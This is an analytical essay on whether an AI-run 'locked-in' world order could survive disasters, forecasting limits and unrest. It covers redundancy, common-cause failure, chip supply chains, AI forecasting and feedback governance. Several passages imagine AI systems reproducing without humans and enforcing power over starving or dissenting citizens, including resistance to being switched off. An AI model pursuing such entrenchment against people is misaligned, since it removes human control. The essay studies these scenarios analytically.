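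## Could an AI-run order survive physical disasters?

Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are easier to plan for than inventions because scientists already know roughly what they do and how often they happen. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that natural disasters would not be a significant threat to a dominant institution for at least millions of years.

A local disaster such as an earthquake can destroy a data centre, but an AI-run institution would keep its records, its AI systems and everything it needs to rebuild in many places, and would replace each copy it lost. Only a disaster that struck the whole world at once could destroy every copy.

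Pandemics, large asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes might destroy an institution run by people. An AI-run institution would not need human workers, and machines can't catch diseases. A self-copying program might still arise by accident and spread like a virus. But biological viruses evolve through errors in copying their genes, and error correction would remove nearly all such errors from software.

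Impacts and supervolcanoes do their worldwide damage mainly by throwing up particles that dim the sun for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. An institution with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could wait for the sky to clear. This seems feasible as far as energy goes, since a one-gigawatt reactor uses only about 25 tonnes of fuel a year. In the very long run, the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, so the institution would have to leave. It could settle a few solar systems close enough for messages to arrive within years.

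### How copies preserve information

The simplest form of error correction is a majority vote. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a machine resets any copies that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year, which has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening. With 31 copies, at least 16 would have to flip. A mind of a trillion bits stored with 31 copies of each bit would have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of losing any bits in a million years.

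Engineers have codes that achieve similar reliability with much less storage. Computation can use voting too, with several pieces of hardware doing each step and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that a calculation of *w* steps then requires work proportional to *w* log *w*. Going from a trillion steps to a thousand trillion would multiply the work by about 1,250 instead of 1,000, a small increase.

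The copies protect the information only if something keeps checking them. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled data held on two disks. If nobody looked for silent errors, the chance of losing the data within 50 years was 79%. Checking the disks three times a year reduced it to 0.8%. Even with these checks, the chance rose to 7.8% if one failure made the next ten times as likely, for instance because the disks shared a power supply.

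### A million years of disasters

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord put the chance that a supervolcano causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a collapse without recovery, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Finnveden and colleagues cite the same figure from Ord for all natural risks combined. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so a civilisation that faced this risk throughout would have a chance of (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, of lasting that long, and a 5% chance of lasting three million years.

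The claim that an AI-run order could last millions of years therefore depends on AI making society much safer than it is now. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 95,000 per century. Immunity to disease would hardly lower this figure, because Ord does not count pandemics as natural risks. Nearly all of the reduction would have to come from surviving volcanic eruptions.

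These results depend heavily on a figure that Ord considers rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers only aim at "the right order of magnitude". The chance of lasting a million years is 72% if the true risk is 1 in 30,000 per century, but 4% if it is 1 in 3,000.

The best evidence that natural extinction risks are low is that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* to argue that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. A species at that limit would have a 32% chance of lasting another million years. The true risk could be far lower,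 but two million years is too short a record to prove it. By the same standard, a 90% chance of lasting another million years could only be supported by a record of about 22 million years.

An AI-run order could not rely on humanity's record of surviving natural disasters. Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that our ancestors' survival reveals little about a civilisation that depends on technology. Solar storms did people almost no harm before the industrial era, but the storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of how often storms of that size occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. An AI-run order would need electricity even more than we do.

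The table converts estimated rates into expected numbers, assuming the rates stay constant. The figure for solar storms comes from Baum's survey, and those for supervolcanoes and asteroids come from Ord's interview. The figure for flood basalts, which are enormous lava flows, comes from ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*.

| Event | Estimated rate | Expected number in a million years |
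|---|---|---|
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | One every 100 to 500 years | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 200 per century | 50 |
| Start of a flood basalt | One every 20 to 30 million years | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 1.5 million per century | 0.007 |

Ord's two figures for supervolcanoes imply that about one eruption in fifty would be an existential catastrophe for people. This may be too pessimistic, since ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause extinction. An AI-run order would need less than about a 1-in-475 chance of failing at each eruption to have a 90% chance of surviving fifty of them. A flood basalt eruption can last hundreds of thousands of years, so energy stores meant for a few dark years might not be enough.

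### What the copies have in common

Suppose an order keeps ten copies of its controlling AI system, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given century. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. Now suppose they also share a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of disabling all of them at once. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, however many copies the order adds. Three copies already bring the risk close to that minimum, so the other seven reduce it very little. With the shared flaw, the order has a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

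Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it is fair to assume copies fail independently only for small hardware errors, and they spread the copies around the world to deal with larger ones. Distance protects the copies from a single earthquake, but a fault in software they share could still disable them all. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

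Baker and colleagues give other examples of correlated failure, such as losing an encryption key that is needed to read every copy. For the disks they modeled, each additional copy multiplies the expected life of the data by about 4 million if failures are independent, but only by about ten at the strongest correlation they considered.

### Chips and electricity

An archive is useless without a working machine to run it. Baker and colleagues put the typical life of computing hardware at five years. Even if an AI-run order built machines that lasted fifty years, it would have to replace each one 20,000 times in a million years. It would therefore need backups of the entire industry that makes the machines, as well as of its software.

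Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that if everyone died, AI systems could keep reproducing only if they had robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings and maintain power stations. She thinks AI systems can't do this today but more likely than not will be able to within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

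Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do every task. Such AI could run this industry, but people might still be running it. Cotra points out that if people still maintained the power stations, capable AI might struggle to replace them in time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its backup across the river took over correctly, but staff could not reach it through the chaos, and it eventually stopped.

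Lee also argues that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook, so restarting the factories without them might take decades. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that capable AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. If she is right, an AI-run order could keep copies of this knowledge in many places.

Chip factories are harder to copy than software. Baum cites research that identifies seven places where a volcanic eruption could do outsized damage to the world economy, including Taiwan, a major maker of chips. An order that inherited today's industry would have its most advanced chip factories in only a few places, even though its software would be almost everywhere. It could build more factories and keep some in reserve.

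Power grids have a similar weakness, because a solar storm can drive damaging currents through long transmission lines on several continents at once. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. Some studies estimate that a storm like the one in 1859 would cause trillions of dollars in damage and take several years to recover from, although Baum notes that the studies disagree a great deal. There is also evidence of more extreme solar events in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994. Spare transformers and local generators would be a modest expense for a world government, so the risk is more a reason to prepare than to expect failure.

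A long outage could end the order even if its archives survived. If most of the machines that watch and police the population stopped for two years, people could seize the factories and weapons and would have no reason to restart the old system.

### Different designs and what they cost

The usual remedy for common-cause failure is diversity. Suppose the order runs two designs, each with its own 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a fatal flaw, and the surviving design can always rebuild the other. If the flaws are unrelated, the order's chance of lasting a million years rises from 37% with one design to 99.99% with two. If one flaw in a hundred affects both designs, the chance is still 99%.

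It is hard to produce two designs whose flaws are unrelated. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately. Across a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If one AI system wrote both designs for an order, the designs would probably share even more mistakes.

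Staged updates are cheaper. After its failure, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates to a few machines first. This catches flaws that appear quickly, but not flaws that appear only under rare conditions, such as a severe solar storm, or flaws that were in the system from the start.

Using diverse designs weakens the uniformity that is supposed to keep the order frozen. Two designs could interpret the same constitution differently even if their goals hadn't drifted. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with complex goals would probably prefer a central source of interpretation, because parts with slightly different values might conflict. They suggest keeping several interpreters and settling disagreements before anyone acts on them. That would help, but every design would then rely on the same procedure for settling disagreements, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

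The order could limit this problem by varying only its chips, power sources and operating software, while giving every copy the same goals and way of interpreting them. It would then be well protected against solar storms and faulty updates, but a mistake in the goals or their interpretation would still affect every copy.

### Whether the people survive too

A nuclear reactor can keep machines running through a volcanic winter, but it does not by itself feed people. Ord says the main danger from such a winter is that cold shortens the growing season. This would hardly affect machines. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other modellers expect much less smoke. A very large eruption would threaten people in much the same way, by damaging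 harvests.

An order that cared about its people could prepare for this. Feeding 8 billion people for three years would take roughly 5 billion tonnes of grain, or nearly two years of the world's cereal harvest. A rich world government could build up that reserve over a few decades and produce some food without sunlight, though the order's own survival would not depend on either.

The argument about natural disasters therefore gives much better reason to think the machines would survive than that the people would. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, an order could remain locked in after most of its citizens had starved. Machines could keep enforcing a ban on certain weapons, for example, even with no people left. But a guarantee of democratic decision-making needs voters, and survivors who had seen the machines keep their power while their families went hungry might vote to switch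 them off.

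## Limits of prediction for an AI-managed order facing novel shocks

A government that knew about a volcanic winter ten years ahead could stockpile food in time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict so well that leaders would be much less likely to lose their influence through a mistake. But better AI would help a lot with some obstacles to prediction and hardly at all with others, so how well it could predict an event depends on why that event is hard to predict.

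### Chaos

Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow exponentially. If the initial error is *e* and doubles every *τ* days, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, the forecast is useful for

*T* = *τ* · log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. With a doubling time of two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Forecasting a full year further ahead would take measurements about 10^55 times as accurate.

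Better measurements can probably extend weather forecasts only so far. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If an error takes two days to spread from features 100 kilometres wide to features twice as wide, one day from 50 kilometres to 100, half a day from 25 to 50, and so on, finer instruments would keep adding warning time, but the total could never exceed four days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would add at most five days to forecasts of day-to-day weather.

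AI does not remove the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, and it can hide that limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) made tiny changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The resulting differences grew more slowly at first than they do in physics-based models. A planner who trusted Pangu-Weather on this point would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

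Chaos makes the timing of events harder to predict than their frequency. Nobody can predict which week in 2090 a hurricane will hit Florida, but climatologists can estimate how many will hit in a decade, which is enough to decide how high to build a sea wall. An order that can survive a storm at any time has little need to predict when one will come, if past storms are a good guide to how severe future ones can get.

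### Storms with no precedent

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, so they may fail on storms stronger than any in the record. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained versions of the model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, removing all cyclones of Category 3 or above from one version's data. They then had each version forecast Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. It forecast ordinary weather around the world about as well as the others, so its accuracy on ordinary weather did not reveal the problem.

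When the team removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from other basins. Sun's later work on the April 2024 storm in Dubai found something similar. The rainfall was about twice the region's highest in the training data, yet the AI model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead because it had been trained on comparable storms elsewhere. These models can forecast a known kind of event in a new place, but they seem unable to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. A world government would have data from everywhere, which would help with shocks that are new only locally, but it would have no instrument records of a supervolcanic eruption.

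AI now predicts the paths of more ordinary storms very well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based system. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, gave better probabilities for a storm's position in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The study included only cyclones that reached hurricane strength, so it does not measure how often the models predict storms that never form.

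A model can also forecast well on average but badly for unusual storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but worse than they did for the rare typhoons that turned suddenly. Newer models may have fixed this.

An AI-run order could use both methods, relying on physics-based models for the most extreme cases because the laws of physics also hold in storms that have never happened. It could also simulate disasters to practise on. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, it then took a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012, and its central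 pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms in emergency planning. These simulated crises are much better than ones that officials make up, but they require a trustworthy model, and nobody has equations of comparable quality for crowds or governments.

### Questions with a deadline

For political and economic events, the best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In late August, shortly before the contest ended, AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by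 only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, better shows how good these forecasts are. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and an infallible one scores 100. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record, score 68.9, and the best AI systems score 68.8. Giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not would also score 68.9. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from July 2024, when the superforecasters answered different questions and worked largely alone. The objection to exact parity is fair, but AI forecasting has clearly improved a great deal.

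These tournaments cover a narrow range of questions. Metaculus gives two typical examples from its spring 2026 round: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The answers came within months. Someone had to think of each question and set the rules for judging the answer, so a shock that nobody has imagined never appears in a tournament.

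Tournaments are also a poor test of forecasts about rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year. Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who correctly says 0.5% beats one who always says zero by an average of only 0.000025 points per question. The second forecaster would score almost as well for centuries but would never recommend preparing. Metaculus instructed its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for winning a tournament, but an order meant to last a million years must also withstand the rare periods when the world changes quickly.

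### Forecasts that change behaviour

Unlike hurricanes, people respond to forecasts. Suppose 10% of households would hoard grain if the government said nothing, and a public forecast that *f*% will hoard raises the figure to (10 + 0.5*f*)%. A forecast of 10% leads 15% to hoard. If the government then forecasts 15%, the figure becomes 17.5%, and repeated corrections settle at 20%, which is accurate. If people react more strongly, so that the figure is (10 + 1.2*f*)% up to a maximum of 100%, the corrected forecasts rise from 10% to 22% to about 36% and eventually reach 100%, the only accurate public forecast.

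Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper of that name. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on the behaviour it has influenced leads to a stable result if people respond weakly enough, but may never do so if they respond strongly. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had shown in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists whenever people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Reflexivity therefore need not make accurate prediction impossible. The problem in the second grain example is that the accurate forecast predicts a panic.

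The order could keep its forecast secret, although people might guess it when they saw trucks moving grain. It could also ration grain to prevent hoarding. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A dominant institution willing to use the necessary force could make many of its predictions about people come true.

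The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their plans too. For example, farmers may keep their own stores of grain because the state has rarely opened its granaries. Once the state promises to open them in every drought, farmers have less reason to store grain, and a forecast based on the old records will underestimate how much they need from the state.

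A frozen order whose rules stayed the same for centuries would have an unusual advantage in prediction, because its data would remain relevant for longer and people's responses to the rules might become familiar. This would not help when it changed its policies to deal with something new, which is when it would most need a forecast.

Rulers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as whether cutting the grain ration would cause riots. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about causes, since a government might cut rations only in years when people were already angry. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this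 with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Nobody can do this with a country, but an order could try a policy in randomly chosen districts first.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know in advance what people will discover. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man has to describe one, and in doing so he invents it.

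Popper also applied his argument to machines. If a computer worked out this year what it would discover next year, it would already have made the discovery. A more capable computer would make discoveries sooner but face the same limit, so more data or processing power would not remove it.

One can still predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. For decades, engineers correctly expected chips to hold ever more transistors, without knowing how later engineers would manage it. Popper also accepted that his argument allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions. An order may need only general predictions like these. It can keep a spare encryption method ready in case someone breaks the current one, even if the method of attack is unknown.

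Predicting the rate of discovery is difficult too. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, that year. One failure would prove little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters' methods don't work well on this subject.

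Popper's proof is about predicting one's own discoveries. An order whose machines were far ahead of its citizens could predict many of the citizens' inventions, because the machines would already have made them. It could still fail to predict what its machines would discover, unless it stopped their research or nothing was left to discover.

### Citizens who hide what they think

Forecasting unrest requires honest data about what people want, but, as Kuran argued, people hide their opposition when voicing it is dangerous. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), political scientists Yang and Roberts examine what happens when AI systems learn from the records such people leave.

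In an earlier study, the two researchers trained simple language models on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, which is censored by the Chinese government, and Wikipedia, which is not. The models learned very different associations for words such as "democracy" and "freedom". Yang later combined an experiment on AI with data about censorship in China. His findings, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), show that AI was less accurate at censorship where past censorship and repression had been greater. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed what they really wanted, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

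More data may not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose 300 of 1,000 citizens oppose the government. If speech is safe and 240 of them voice their opposition, only about 8% of the people who stay silent are opponents. If speech is dangerous and only 15 speak up, 29% of the silent people are opponents, close to the 30% in the whole population, so the AI learns almost nothing from a person's silence. Watching a million citizens instead of a thousand would give the same percentages, only more precisely. In a crisis the other 285 might speak up, and the AI would have learned what opposition looks like from 15 unusually brave people.

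Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. Closer observation might help more than Yang's argument suggests, because people can choose their words in public but would struggle to control their pulse, their sleep and every private conversation. But once they learned what the sensors measured and what the state punished, they would adapt as far as they could. A racing pulse also shows that someone is upset without showing why.

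A dominant institution could take the simpler step of not punishing people for their opinions. Complaints pose little threat to it, so it could allow free speech and anonymous surveys and get much better data than today's autocracies. This would work if the order's permanent core were only a ban on certain weapons, but not if the core required reverence for a particular religion, because the order would then have to punish opinions it needed to know about.

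MacAskill suggests that rulers could instead design future citizens to endorse the regime, which would remove the need to watch them. These citizens would never rebel, but they might also fail to complain when a policy harmed them, unless their designers had preserved their ability to do so.

Officials can distort data as well. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials will manipulate any figures that affect their careers and that machine learning is very unlikely to solve this. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated harvests, and the state took grain that villages needed to survive. AI officials would have no careers, but an AI system trained to raise the reported harvest could learn to inflate the figure.

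Today's autocracies can partly make up for bad data by using data from freer countries. Yang found that the existence of the free world can make AI better at censoring. A repressive world government would have no free countries to get data from.

### Knowledge that no office has

Much useful knowledge is missing from official records even when nobody is afraid. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which ship is sailing half-empty, and that no central office could collect them all before they went out of date. Prices pass on what people need to know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users around the world use less of it without knowing what happened.

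Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this case for decentralisation. It can turn workers' local knowledge into data and process far more data than a human office could. Their argument is strongest where machines do the work, because a machine can transmit its sensor readings almost immediately, as Hayek's ship could do with its cargo space.

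Knowledge that people produce only by making choices is harder for an AI to collect. Someone may not know how much they would give up for a larger house until they have to decide. If nobody could choose, there would be none of this data to collect. An order could let people buy and sell, but it would then be relying on prices, as Hayek recommended.

ForecastBench indirectly tests whether AI can replace markets as a way to combine scattered information. It shows some forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where traders bet on events. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably did better. This suggests that AI has not yet made markets redundant. But the test is demanding, because prices already include much of what is publicly known, and it covers bets on events rather than the supply of goods such as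 tin.

### Reserves instead of forecasts

An order with enough food, energy and spare factories could avoid most of these problems by responding to shocks after they happened instead of predicting them. COVID-19 shows that this can work. Almost nobody had predicted that particular virus, but Moderna used an existing method to design its vaccine within days of seeing the genome in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the following year. AI could shorten the design stage only slightly, but automated factories might save months.

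The faster the order can respond to a shock, the smaller the reserves it needs. If a disaster cuts food production by 40% and the order needs 18 months to build replacement greenhouses, it needs about seven months' worth of food in storage. If it can build them in six months, it needs less than two and a half months' worth.

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing such preparations without first agreeing on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to generate many possible futures, test each plan in all of them, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again. They often compare plans by their "regret", which is how much worse a plan performs in a given future than the best plan for that future.

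Suppose storing enough grain for one year costs 2, and each year without food costs 30.

| Grain in storage | Cost if harvests are normal | Cost if harvests fail for one year | Cost if harvests fail for three years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 90 | 84 |
| One year | 2 | 2 | 62 | 56 |
| Three years | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The three-year store is never far from the best choice. It is cheapest on average only if the chance of a three-year failure is above 1 in 15, so planners only have to decide whether the chance could plausibly be that high. Judging by regret alone would justify expensive protection against almost impossible disasters.

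The method is well suited to AI, which could test far more futures than a human team and find a dangerous combination of drought, crop disease and power failure that no official had considered. But a simulation covers only what is in its model, so a plan that looks robust in a million simulated futures may still fail when hit by an event the model left out, as the firebreaks in Carlson and Doyle's forest did.

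General-purpose reserves would help an AI-managed order cope with shocks it cannot predict. Electricity, raw materials and adaptable factories are useful in more kinds of emergency than a stockpile of one vaccine. The order would also need enough different responses to match the different kinds of shock, which is roughly what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety.

Reserves are of little use against a shock that moves faster than the response, such as a fault that spreads through a power grid in seconds. They also do not help if nobody notices the problem, as when ranchers' grassland slowly lost its resistance to drought while yields were rising. And they cannot counter a new religion or a new idea about marriage that makes people stop wanting what the order was built to protect.

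Using the reserves may also require powers that the frozen rules do not allow. If a constitution barred the government from moving people by force, the order could not lawfully evacuate a city whose residents refused to leave, even if it had food, vehicles and empty houses ready.

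## Governing by feedback: the cybernetic and homeostatic model

A government that responds to shocks after they happen needs a way to decide when to act and how strongly. It can borrow one from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. The government chooses a few quantities, sets limits for them and corrects whatever pushes them outside those limits. An AI-run order could govern this way, changing its policies as needed to keep those quantities within their limits.

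### What a thermostat can and cannot do

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns on the heater if the room is too cold. This is feedback control, in which the results of earlier actions determine the next action. It needs no forecast, and it works the same way whether the room cooled because of the weather or because someone left a door open.

The main weakness of feedback control is that it responds only after something has gone wrong. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a heated water bath, whose thermostat cannot react to a cold flask until the water starts to cool. The steadier the temperature, the less information the thermostat receives about disturbances, so its control is never perfect. Suppose a heater adds 9 degrees of warmth for each degree of error. A cold spell that would have cooled the room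 by 10 degrees then cools it by 1, because that 1-degree error makes the heater supply the other 9. A stronger heater would reduce the error but not eliminate it.

Ashby thought small errors were usually worth accepting to prevent large ones. That is reasonable for a slow fall in grain stocks, but less so for an engineered plague, which might spread widely before anyone fell ill. A regulator can instead react to the cause of an error. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, use the example of a cow in a cold wind. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. A government can react this way only where it can recognise a threat in advance, so the limits of forecasting still apply.

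Delays can turn a good correction into a harmful one. Suppose an official faces a surplus of 10 and each month subtracts 1.2 times the latest reported surplus. With current figures, the surplus goes from 10 to −2 (a shortage) to 0.4 and soon disappears. With figures that are a month old, it goes 10, 10, −2, −14, −12, 5, 19, and the swings keep growing. AI could speed up the reporting, but it could not shorten the decades between a change in the birth rate and its full effect on the population.

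### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat wired backwards would turn off the heater whenever the room got cold, and it could not repair its own wiring. In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from this kind of mistake, and he described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position controlled an electric current that pushed the other three. Depending on how the units were connected, the magnets either returned to the centre after a push or swung away from it. Each unit also had a 25-position switch, which changed the connections according to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Whenever a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch stepped through new positions until the magnet came back.

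Ashby tested a single unit by reversing one of its connections. The magnet swung further and further out until the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He compared this with an aeroplane autopilot connected backwards, which would keep making a roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until it was large enough to trigger new connections.

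He called such a system "ultrastable" and thought that animals learn in much the same way. An animal has essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for it to survive. When one of them strays outside those limits, the animal changes its behaviour until the variable returns. Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as one that handles ordinary disturbances with its existing organisation and reorganises itself to handle another type.

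The homeostat is the clearest model of AI-managed adaptation, because every connection in it could change while the 45-degree limit stayed fixed. An order built this way could abolish ministries, rewrite its tax laws or replace markets with rationing, as long as its essential variables stayed within their limits. It would be much harder to break than an order that froze those policies.

But an order governed by feedback would protect only what it measured. A ban on certain weapons translates fairly well into a number to keep at zero. Reverence for a particular religion is harder to measure, so an order that tried to protect it might end up protecting attendance at services instead.

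Rewiring by trial and error is also dangerous when the trials take place in the real world. Ashby notes that an animal has to start changing its behaviour well before its essential variables reach the limits of survival. Suppose one policy in three would end a food shortage, each failed policy uses up 5% of normal food stocks, and the order collapses when stocks fall to 60% of normal. If the order starts changing policies when stocks are at 80%, it has time for four attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is about 20%. If it starts at 90%, it has time for six, and the chance falls to 9%. Starting earlier would also cause more unnecessary upheavals.

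The number of attempts can grow enormously when many things have to be right at once. If stability depends on 20 policies, each with one right setting out of two, an order that changes them all at random needs about a million attempts on average, but one that can test each policy separately needs about 40. The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, an interview with the historian of science Andrew Pickering, mentions Ashby's conclusion that a large number of freely interacting parts could take longer than the age of the universe to settle. An AI could choose its trials much more intelligently than with Ashby's random numbers, but it would still benefit from keeping the parts of the government fairly separate.

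In another experiment, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable because its new settings depended on it. The Greenland Norse had a similar problem after they came to rely on seals.

### More kinds of trouble than responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. He explained it as a game in which an opponent chooses a disturbance and the regulator, having seen it, chooses a response. The table below has eight disturbances and four responses, and the numbers in the middle columns are the outcomes.

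| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D | Best outcome available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 (with A) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 (with B) |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 (with C) |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 (with D) |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 (with A) |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 (with B) |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 (with C) |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 (with D) |

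The regulator can get outcome 1, its target, against only four of the eight disturbances. At best, it can limit the results to two outcomes, 1 and 5. Rearranging the table would not help, as long as each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so four responses can produce it for at most four, and eight disturbances must lead to at least 8/4 = 2 outcomes. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses a variety of 2, which leaves at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of variety in the outcomes.

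In practice, one response often works against several disturbances. A full granary helps in a drought, a flood or a plague of locusts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts another term for buffering, the variety that a system absorbs without any decision. This term gives a mathematical reason to keep general-purpose reserves. One bit of buffering would reduce the minimum in this example to a single outcome.

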